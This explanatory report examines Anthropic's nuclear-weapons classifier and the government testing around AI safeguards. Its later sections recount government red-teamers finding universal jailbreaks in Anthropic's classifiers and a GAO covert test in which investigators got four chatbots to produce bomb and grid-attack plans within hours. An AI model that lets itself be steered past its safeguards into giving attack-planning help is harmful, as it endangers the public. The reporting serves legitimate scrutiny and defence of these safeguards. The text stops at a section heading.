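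Defenders of the arrangement can say that no one else could have done the job. Wendin Smith of the NNSA told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". She meant the earlier testing of Claude, but the point applies at least as well to the filter. An outside auditor without access to weapons secrets would be more independent, but could not tell whether the labels were right.

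This is a good argument for having the NNSA check the filter, but a weaker one for having the same people write the criteria and mark the results. The agency and the laboratories employ many people who know about weapons, and some of them could have tested the filter without working on the list. They may have done so, but Anthropic's account does not identify the people involved.

Anthropic can also fairly reply that it called the testing preliminary. A few hundred invented prompts are a reasonable first test of a new filter, and a bad result would have been a good reason not to deploy it. Even the bottom of the 91–97% range would be a respectable start. But the test is weaker evidence for the company's claim in the same post that the filter "appears to strike the right balance" between too much caution and too little, because it included so few benign prompts and no difficult ones.

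The filter was then also checked on real conversations rather than invented prompts, and Anthropic says it did well. But it wrongly flagged some conversations about the Middle East, so its actual false positive rate is above zero. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate is closer to 0.1% or 3.6% without knowing how many false flags there were and how many nuclear conversations the filter checked.

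## Does a filter help if the model has never seen secret documents?

In WIRED in October 2025, Heidy Khlaaf argued that Anthropic's nuclear filter is moot, even if it makes no mistakes, if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, because a language model is only as good as its training data. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies. According to the institute's summary, she called the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre.

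This conclusion depends on the assumptions that a model cannot work out a secret from public material and that secrets are the only thing worth blocking. Khlaaf had already defended something close to the first assumption. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker wrote that the neural networks behind today's chatbots "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning the range of material they learned from. They also considered the focus on AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction hypothetical, and thought it drew attention away from the AI systems that armies already use for surveillance and targeting.

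The same paper recommends judging an AI system against a specific claim that could be false. "Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon" is too broad for that, because a filter could be meant to stop different kinds of help.

### Recital, synthesis and practical help

| Kind of help | Example | Must the model have seen the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Recital | Repeating a passage from a classified report | Yes |
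| Synthesis | Combining open papers into a design idea that the government keeps secret | No |
| Practical help | Finding out why a user keeps failing at a step that textbooks describe | No |

Khlaaf's objection is strongest when the concern is that a model will recite secret documents. Axios described the filter as a way to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy probing Claude for weapons secrets. If catching that spy were the filter's only purpose, she would be nearly right, since nobody can extract a document from a model that was never trained on it.

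Some secrets end up in public text by accident, like the reports that sat on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library in the 1970s, and a model trained on much of the internet may have absorbed a few without its makers noticing. A company could also train a special version on government documents. Khlaaf and colleagues note that AI companies already adapt commercial models with military data, and that attackers can sometimes recover training data by studying a model's answers.

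A model trained on secret documents would pose a real danger of reciting them, but a filter would be a poor remedy. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), pointed out that people can jailbreak AI systems (trick them into misbehaving) despite safeguards. It is safer to keep secrets out of any model the public can use.

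A model that has never seen secret documents can still help someone who is stuck on a published step, because that person needs advice rather than secret information. Anthropic's filter is at least partly aimed at this kind of help, since the NNSA's indicators describe conversations about developing nuclear weapons, whether or not they contain classified facts.

It is harder to settle whether a model could piece together weapons knowledge from open sources. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that models trained on open scientific literature may be able to guide less experienced people through making a weapon. Companies train their models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for it, and Allison and Herzog expect some of that skill to carry over to weapons work, even if no company intends it.

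They also cite a more sceptical view, that states may struggle to bring new technology into their nuclear programmes because the technology is complex and the states' institutions are weak. Their own evidence is mostly argument. The article includes a mathematical model that subtracts the world's ability to detect a secret weapons programme from a country's ability to hide one. But they chose the starting values themselves, 50 for detection and 20 for hiding, and they present it as a way to organise the debate, not as a forecast.

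Public text may not contain a finished weapon design, but it contains most of the physics and engineering behind one. Whether a model that synthesizes a design has gone beyond its training data therefore depends on whether the data must include the design itself or only the knowledge behind it. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory tested whether people could produce a design from that public knowledge.

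### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about which "Nth country" would be next. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, ran a project to find out whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the project.

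Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their PhDs in physics. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that was powerful enough to matter militarily and would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations even in small numbers. They could read only open literature, but the laboratory gave them unclassified technical support and ran calculations for them on its computers.

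All three were supposed to avoid classified information, but they received Q clearances because any weapon design they produced would be "born secret". They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the organisers feared that an experienced weapons designer might give away an answer with a raised eyebrow. NNSA experts face a similar problem when an uncleared engineer shows them a chatbot's answer, since their reaction could reveal classified information.

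The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three. The final design was detailed enough for a machine shop to have built the device. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. Dobson and Selden did not learn whether it would have worked until after they had briefed the laboratory. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

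In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a memo inviting State Department colleagues to hear about the project, Fulton (1967) called the design workable and its implications fairly serious. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test explosion, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

The experiment shows that by 1966 a few good physicists could use public sources alone to produce information that the government considers Restricted Data. A model might fail at the same task, but its makers can't rule out success just because they never gave it a classified document.

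The Energy Department apparently considers even a selection of useful public sources sensitive. When it released the reports on the experiment, its reviewers blacked out the whole bibliography, although the physicists had been restricted to open publications. A list of the useful publications would save a weapons designer a lot of reading.

Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. The Livermore case is better evidence because an experienced weapons designer judged its result.

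### From a design to a bomb

Nobody built the Livermore device, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that the reactor and processing plants needed to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

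This is also where traditional nuclear safeguards apply. These are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses seals, cameras and operating records to check that countries are not diverting material from civilian plants. A chatbot filter does none of this, and anyone who equates the two will overestimate the filter. It might still help with the final work on a weapon, which inspectors see little of. Allison and Herzog point out that this work can take place in small laboratories, which are much harder to detect than the plants that make the material.

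The physicists were also unusually able. At a later briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, and Frank suggested not, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also doubted that a country could acquire the bomb from a few pieces of paper. He thought even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to pass on. Scholars call the missing part tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practising and by working beside others who have it.

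A chatbot might supply some of this, since a user can describe what went wrong and ask why, but the user also has to recognise a bad answer. In *Nature* in September 2026, Khlaaf said that AI's low reliability in life-or-death settings concerned her far more than the idea of it wiping out humanity, according to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. She was not discussing the filter, but unreliable answers would be a serious problem for a novice trying to design a weapon. They would matter less to a trained physicist, who could check the calculations.

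Sceptics can also use the experiment to argue against the filter. A country that can afford a reactor and several hundred staff can probably find three good physicists, and blocking Claude's help with the design would hardly slow it down. The filter would matter more against a small group that had stolen fissile material but had no weapons expertise. Selden said decades later that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The dispute over the filter is largely about how much of that technical skill an AI model can replace, which an experiment from the 1960s can't measure.

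### What current models add

The NNSA has probably measured some of this. Wendin Smith of the NNSA told Axios in 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. But neither the agency nor Anthropic has published the results of the tests of Claude, and the decisive ones are presumably classified.

The most detailed public evidence comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They measured "uplift", or how much better people do with a model than with public tools alone. They asked 527 teams of non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some teams used an unreleased Amazon model, while others had only an ordinary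 search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which teams had used the model.

In the nuclear part, 46 teams planned with the model from the start and 89 planned without it, and 45 of those 89 then revised their plans with the model's help. The researchers found no material uplift in either the new plans or the revised ones, although reviewers rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 26% of the nuclear cases. On the least favourable of the experts' average ratings, the model-assisted plans had about an 8% chance of success.

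This is only modestly reassuring about nuclear weapons, because the teams didn't have to design one. They played a smuggler with $75,000 trying to obtain nuclear material and move it across a border, which is closer to practical help than to synthesis. The participants had taken at most two courses in nuclear science, so the study can't show what the model would add for a physicist. The technical graders may not have worked on weapons either, since long experience at nuclear reactors was enough to qualify.

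The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when teams wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. This strict test guards against false alarms, but a smaller benefit could easily go unnoticed with groups of this size. Nobody could check the grades against real outcomes because the plans were never carried out.

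The only field with confirmed uplift was radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material or expose people to it without a nuclear explosion. Amazon responded by training the model on examples of the dangerous requests and updating its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their limits. Amazon developed the model and took part in both rounds of testing, so the tests were not independent, but the company did publish the problem and its response.

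The clearest public evidence of danger concerns radiological plots, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's filter would catch one. Smith mentioned radiological risks, but Anthropic describes the NNSA's indicators as signs of nuclear weapons development.

### Building the filter before the danger is proven

Anthropic's case for the filter holds even if Claude is not dangerous today. The company argued in 2025 that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. Princeton CITP quotes an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic said it had warned about a year earlier that advanced models might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "within 2-3 years". Anthropic added that it now believed those risks were substantially closer.

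Three years after that first warning is roughly autumn 2026. The warning covered several very different dangers, and public evidence does not show that the nuclear danger has materialized.

Still, companies have a good practical reason to start work on a filter early. Anthropic announced its filter 16 months after its partnership with the NNSA began, so a company that waited until a new model clearly helped people design weapons might have to hold the model back for a year or release it without the filter. An unnecessary filter would take up some staff time and wrongly flag some conversations, which seems a fairly minor drawback as long as it only flags them and does not block answers.

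This reasoning would justify a filter against almost any danger someone can imagine, which is its weakness. Khlaaf's charge of security theatre is strongest here, since Anthropic asks the public to accept that the danger is serious enough to need a filter and that the filter works, while the best evidence about the danger is secret. Her objection does not show that the filter is useless, but it is a fair complaint about how little the public can check.

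The case for building a filter early also depends on continued testing and updates. A newer version of Claude might help with steps that older versions failed at, and indicators based on the older versions could omit those steps.

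## What may US officials test, and how independent are they?

Five AI companies have voluntary agreements that let US officials test their new models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, with the AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, after the unit had become CAISI. These agreements cover more companies and more dangers than the NNSA's work with Anthropic. But much of the testing measures what models can do rather than whether their filters work. CAISI has also published little about the testing since June 2026.

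### Which agency tests for what

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 put the Commerce unit in charge of unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It assigned testing for nuclear risks to the Energy Department and called for facilities where the department could run tests using Restricted Data.

The Commerce unit has changed its name twice since then. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026. The division of work seems to have stayed the same through both changes. NIST's current page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its job as leading "unclassified evaluations",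 with a focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and doesn't list nuclear weapons among its examples.

The centre could still play a part in nuclear testing. It coordinates with the Energy Department, among others, and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. According to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part in the centre's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A weapons scientist could therefore join one of the centre's tests, but NIST has not reported that any has.

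The centre's role in testing for hacking became less certain in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency a large part in that testing. Some administration officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. A national security memo the White House published the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

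### What the agreements allow

NIST has summarised the agreements but did not include their full terms in the announcement:

| Subject | What NIST announced | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials can test models before and after release | Whether a company must submit every new model |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards | How often officials test the version that customers will use |
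| Setting | The agreements support testing in classified environments | Whether anyone has run a nuclear test under them |
| Results | The agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" | Whether companies fix what officials find, and who may publish it |

The centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so its agreements with companies probably serve other agencies too. The centre would arrange access to a model, and an agency with the necessary classified information and computers would run the classified tests. A company would then not have to negotiate separately with each agency.

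MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre also renegotiated the two agreements from 2024 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST said only that the new terms followed instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so it is hard to tell whether the testers gained or lost anything.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. If the centre found that a filter failed half the time, the company could release the model anyway. It would risk annoying a government that can put pressure on it in other ways. That risk is a real incentive to act on the finding, but a much less predictable one than a legal requirement.

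### Why 40 evaluations may reveal little about filters

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. NIST did not say how many evaluations covered each subject or how many tested safeguards. It did say that the purpose of removing safeguards was to assess dangerous abilities thoroughly. Tests with that purpose are capability evaluations.

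Removing the safeguards makes sense for this purpose because a refusal hides what the model knows, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. But a test with the filter off can't show whether the filter works.

Suppose experts ask a model 100 dangerous questions with its safeguards off and get 40 useful answers. This capability evaluation shows that the model needs good safeguards. If they then ask the same questions with the safeguards on and get 4 useful answers, they also know that the safeguards stopped 36 of the 40. They need both tests to know this, because a model that knew only 4 of the answers and had no working safeguards would give the same result in the second test. Going by NIST's description, the centre frequently runs the first test, and it is unclear how often anyone runs the second.

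Testers can also leave out the filter by accident. A filter like Anthropic's classifier runs separately from the model, normally on the company's own servers. If engineers copy the model onto a secure government computer, the filter won't be there unless the company installs it too. Tests run before release may also use a filter that the company is still adjusting.

The total of 40 also does not measure how thorough the tests were. The centre has averaged about two tests a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for a small office, and an automated overnight test would count the same as several weeks of red teaming. In some cases the centre has tested working safeguards, and those results are a much better guide to how well filters work than the total is.

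### A small office with no permanent head

The centre has a better claim to independence than the NNSA in one respect, because it did not help build the nuclear filter and would lose nothing if the filter turned out to be bad. But it depends on the companies for access and staff, and on the White House for permission to publish.

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, calculates that the $10 million is about an eighth of what the centre's British counterpart gets, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the centre's.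 The ratios differ mostly because only Transformer counts the loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The centre's funding matters because the people who can test these models can earn far more by building them. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre needed more resources to attract skilled people for "tours of duty". A bill the committee had unanimously approved would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

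If experts join the government temporarily, most will come from the companies they test, and many will go back. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, previously led a team at OpenAI that worked on making models behave as intended. The office would be hard to staff any other way, since few people outside the companies have worked closely with the newest models. But a tester who may want a job at a company next year has a reason to judge it leniently.

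The companies also lobby for the centre. OpenAI has asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised its technical ability. This could mean OpenAI respects the centre's testers, or that it finds them easier to deal with than national security officials. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might have to rethink their release plans if they feared national security officials would hold models back. A company with that worry would prefer a civilian office with no power to block a release, even if it also respected the staff.

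The centre has had little stable leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that he was ousted. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, and AP reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head.

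### How publication stopped, mostly

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Six days later, the Commerce Department's page about them was gone. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link first produced an error message and then led to the centre's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. According to the Wall Street Journal, White House officials had told the centre to take down the announcement while they finished the executive order. The deletion concealed little, because NIST had also emailed the announcement to its subscribers.

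Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported a strong role for the National Security Agency, but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Khanna asked in August why officials had blocked the reports.

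AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is a bit too broad, because the halt was not complete. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, including tests of its resistance to jailbreaks. The same month, the centre and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Khanna cites this assessment in the same letter in which he complains that the centre had stopped publishing. His narrower complaint was that the latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship. Under its new name, the centre has also issued NIST guidance on how to prepare for incidents while training and testing AI systems.

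Still, both of those July assessments concern Chinese models, whose makers have no testing agreement with the centre, and neither shows whether an American company's filter works. Companies could also publish the centre's findings, but when Transformer looked at the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had released with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable, it found several weaknesses credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. The centre may have found nothing, or it may have reported its findings privately.

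The centre has sound reasons to withhold some of this. A detailed report on a hacking model could help hackers, and companies share unreleased products on the understanding that officials will be discreet. But the centre could safely publish the name of each model it has tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the company fixed the problems. Companies would probably take more care with their filters if they knew their failures might be published.

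### Closer to the White House

AP also reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, which AP did not identify. AP cited two former government officials who knew about the conversations and asked not to be named, to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

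Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, saw a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which he thought gave officials more discretion and secrecy. The informality also makes oversight harder. If the centre reports to the White House under a written order, Congress can ask to see the order and question the people responsible, but it would have much more trouble investigating a habit of phoning someone before releasing a report.

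Others told AP that being closer to the president could give the centre more weight and perhaps more money. The case of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in the summer of 2026 supports this view. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the models offline, and later worked with Anthropic to reopen access. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before the controls, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people with influence over the president, and the centre's tests seem to have had little effect on it.

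Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and companies still cite the body's findings in their own documents. The White House had already restricted the American centre's reports before the centre moved closer to it. Closeness might get the centre's warnings to the president faster, which would be valuable if a filter failed badly. It would help people outside the government learn of the failure only if the White House also let the centre publish.

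Companies can instead hire private evaluators, an approach that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both promoted. But AP notes that companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Government testers at least don't depend on the company's fee. Transformer describes a draft bill under which the centre would license private auditors. Companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Congress has not passed the bill.

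### The Energy Department as partner and customer

The Energy Department tests AI models for nuclear dangers, but it also wants to use them. After Claude's nuclear filter was developed, the department formed a broader research partnership with Anthropic, which gives it an interest in the company's success. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. If the NNSA, which is part of the department, found a serious flaw in the filter, the finding would embarrass one of the department's partners.

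This conflict is real but probably modest. A customer has good reasons to want honest test results, and the department would be blamed for a disaster far more than it would benefit from any research tool. The conflict is more likely to affect what the department says in public. An agency can privately tell its partner that a filter has a gap, and the two can then agree not to tell anyone else.

The Commerce centre would be well placed to check the Energy Department's work, but the two departments are also partners. NIST has signed an agreement to work with the Energy Department on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. The agreement covers areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials, and does not appear to involve testing filters. Raman, who welcomed the agreement as head of NIST, has also been running the testing centre. Some members of Congress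 have discussed moving the centre into the Energy Department. This would bring it closer to nuclear expertise and secure computers, but would put both potential examiners of a nuclear filter under the same secretary.

In the WIRED article where she called the filter moot, Khlaaf also asked whether private, largely unregulated companies should have access to extremely sensitive national security data. The filter project is a fairly weak example of such access, because the NNSA brought the model to where the secrets were kept and gave Anthropic only a list that its staff were allowed to receive. Her concern applies more to companies that supply AI systems for everyday government work, which need real documents from officials to be useful. A government that relies on such a system may also find it awkward to announce that its safeguards have failed.

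### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Relations between the state and a company can also become too hostile for good testing. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

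On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems. The department then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

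On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one supply chain risk designation. The law behind that designation defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit the definition. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to a law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

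In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the law did not require bad intent. Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the court counted that training as manipulation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government version of Claude once it was in use, but the court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

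This reasoning matters for safeguards beyond the Pentagon, because training a model to refuse is one of the main ways to stop it from giving dangerous help. The ruling does not threaten the nuclear filter on the public version of Claude, since the government helped build that filter and presumably wants to keep it. But a company that sells to the government now has to consider that officials may treat a refusal they dislike as a security risk. For example, a weapons laboratory might need a version of Claude that answers questions the public filter should flag, and the company would have to be careful about which safeguards it left in place.

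The designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement, despite Anthropic's win in California. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request as of 20 November.

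### Did the dispute interrupt the testing?

The Commerce centre appears to have kept working with Anthropic after Hegseth's designation. The renegotiated agreements were announced two months later. In its account of the export controls, Transformer reports that the centre tested an Anthropic model and that its director held technical meetings with the company, also after March. If the feud was why Burns lost his job, the clearest damage was to the centre's leadership.

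What happened at the NNSA is much less clear. Neither the agency nor Anthropic has publicly said whether their work on the filter continued. The designation applies directly to the Defense Department and its contractors, and the NNSA is part of the Energy Department. But the law the Washington court considered could allow the government to extend the ban to civilian agencies after a review involving several of them, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors also run the nuclear weapons laboratories, and any that work for the Defense Department would have to keep Claude out of that work.

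A ban on using Claude would not necessarily prevent the NNSA from testing it, since a government has good reason to examine a product it doesn't trust. But the filter needs regular updates, which require the agency's experts. If the dispute made officials reluctant to work with Anthropic, the filter could go out of date without anyone deciding to abandon it. No new results have been published since 2025, which could mean either that this has happened or that the partners have continued their work in private.

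## What did outside testers find when they tried working safeguards?

Outside testers have repeatedly got past other safeguards, which they attacked much harder than anyone is known to have attacked the nuclear filter. With Anthropic's help, government testers from CAISI and UK AISI found several ways around another set of the company's filters. In spring 2026, investigators working for Congress got past the safeguards on four popular chatbots without telling the companies. As far as the published accounts show, neither group asked about nuclear weapons, so their results are only indirect evidence about the nuclear filter. They do show how safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them, which Anthropic's test on clear examples could not show.

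### What Anthropic gave the government testers

By September 2025, CAISI and UK AISI had been working with Anthropic for about a year. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both organizations tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses in these filters both before and after Anthropic deployed them.

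The government testers could see much more than someone attacking Claude from an ordinary account, who sees little beyond whether it answers. Anthropic gave them models with no protection, models with full protection, and versions in between, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against more protected ones. The unprotected versions also made the results easier to grade, because they showed what the model could answer without safeguards.

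The testers also received internal documents on how the safeguards fitted together, which weaknesses the company already knew about, and which specific requests it prohibited, so they did not have to search without guidance.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. If a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.6, a tester who changes a request and sees its score fall from 0.95 to 0.70 knows the change brought it closer to getting through, even though it was still blocked. Real attackers normally see only that both versions were blocked, so they might need far longer to find the same flaw, or might never find it.

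The testers also worked with Anthropic over a long period and were in contact with its staff every day during critical phases. The company says this collaboration uncovered more complex flaws than a single evaluation would have.

### What they found and what changed

The testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different harmful requests. Broadly, the testers disguised harmful requests or misled the classifiers about them.

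Anthropic patched some of the flaws and used others to improve what the classifiers could recognise. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that jailbreak but not others of the same type. The testers had also built software that improves attacks automatically, and had recently used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account, so it may not yet have had a complete fix.

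The account, published three weeks after Anthropic announced the nuclear filter, does not mention it. Government red teamers would probably find flaws in that filter too if they spent months attacking it and could see its scores.

The account comes from Anthropic, whose filters failed. The company did not report how many flaws the testers found, which institute found which, or whether anyone repeated the attacks after the fixes. It also did not report how long the attacks took to develop, which would be especially useful to know. A jailbreak that takes an expert an afternoon is a much bigger problem than one that takes a team six weeks, because few criminals have such a team. If the testers published how many hours they needed to break each new version, outsiders could see whether the filters were getting harder to beat.

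Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that testers could bypass its early classifiers entirely. But it chose which findings to include, and paired nearly every flaw with an improvement. Readers can't tell whether the testers reported other problems that the company couldn't fix or didn't consider serious.

OpenAI has described similar work. According to CyberScoop, it worked with UK AISI between May and August 2025 on the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for its user. They concentrated on preventing biological misuse. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance, and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring. So at least two competing companies have shown the same government team their unfinished safeguards.

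### The covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally audits federal agencies for Congress, tested chatbots without asking the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested a study of how people could misuse commercial AI. The resulting report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November.

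GAO tested the four most used platforms as of April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb attack meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

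Each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past the safeguards on all four with common techniques. Each platform produced information for an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans described a vehicle bomb, one a drone attack on the grid, and one an attack on the grid with firearms. All four included specific targets, and three included when to attack. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which company's chatbot produced which plan.

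To check the plans, GAO did its own research, visited sites and interviewed experts. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had read the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. For safety, the investigators modified some of the checks and did not test every instruction. GAO judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a lower standard than whether the attack would succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

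The plans also contained mistakes. Some responses included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb-planning platforms had been free of hallucinations, or confident errors. But GAO's table of results shows that only those two platforms gave exact dates, so the wrong date was probably in one of the bomb plans. Walsh may have been referring only to the instructions for the device.

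GAO usually recommends fixes to federal agencies, but it made no recommendations this time because it was reviewing private products, Walsh explained in an interview reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing on AI safety and may seek to require more rigorous testing.

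### What the companies disputed

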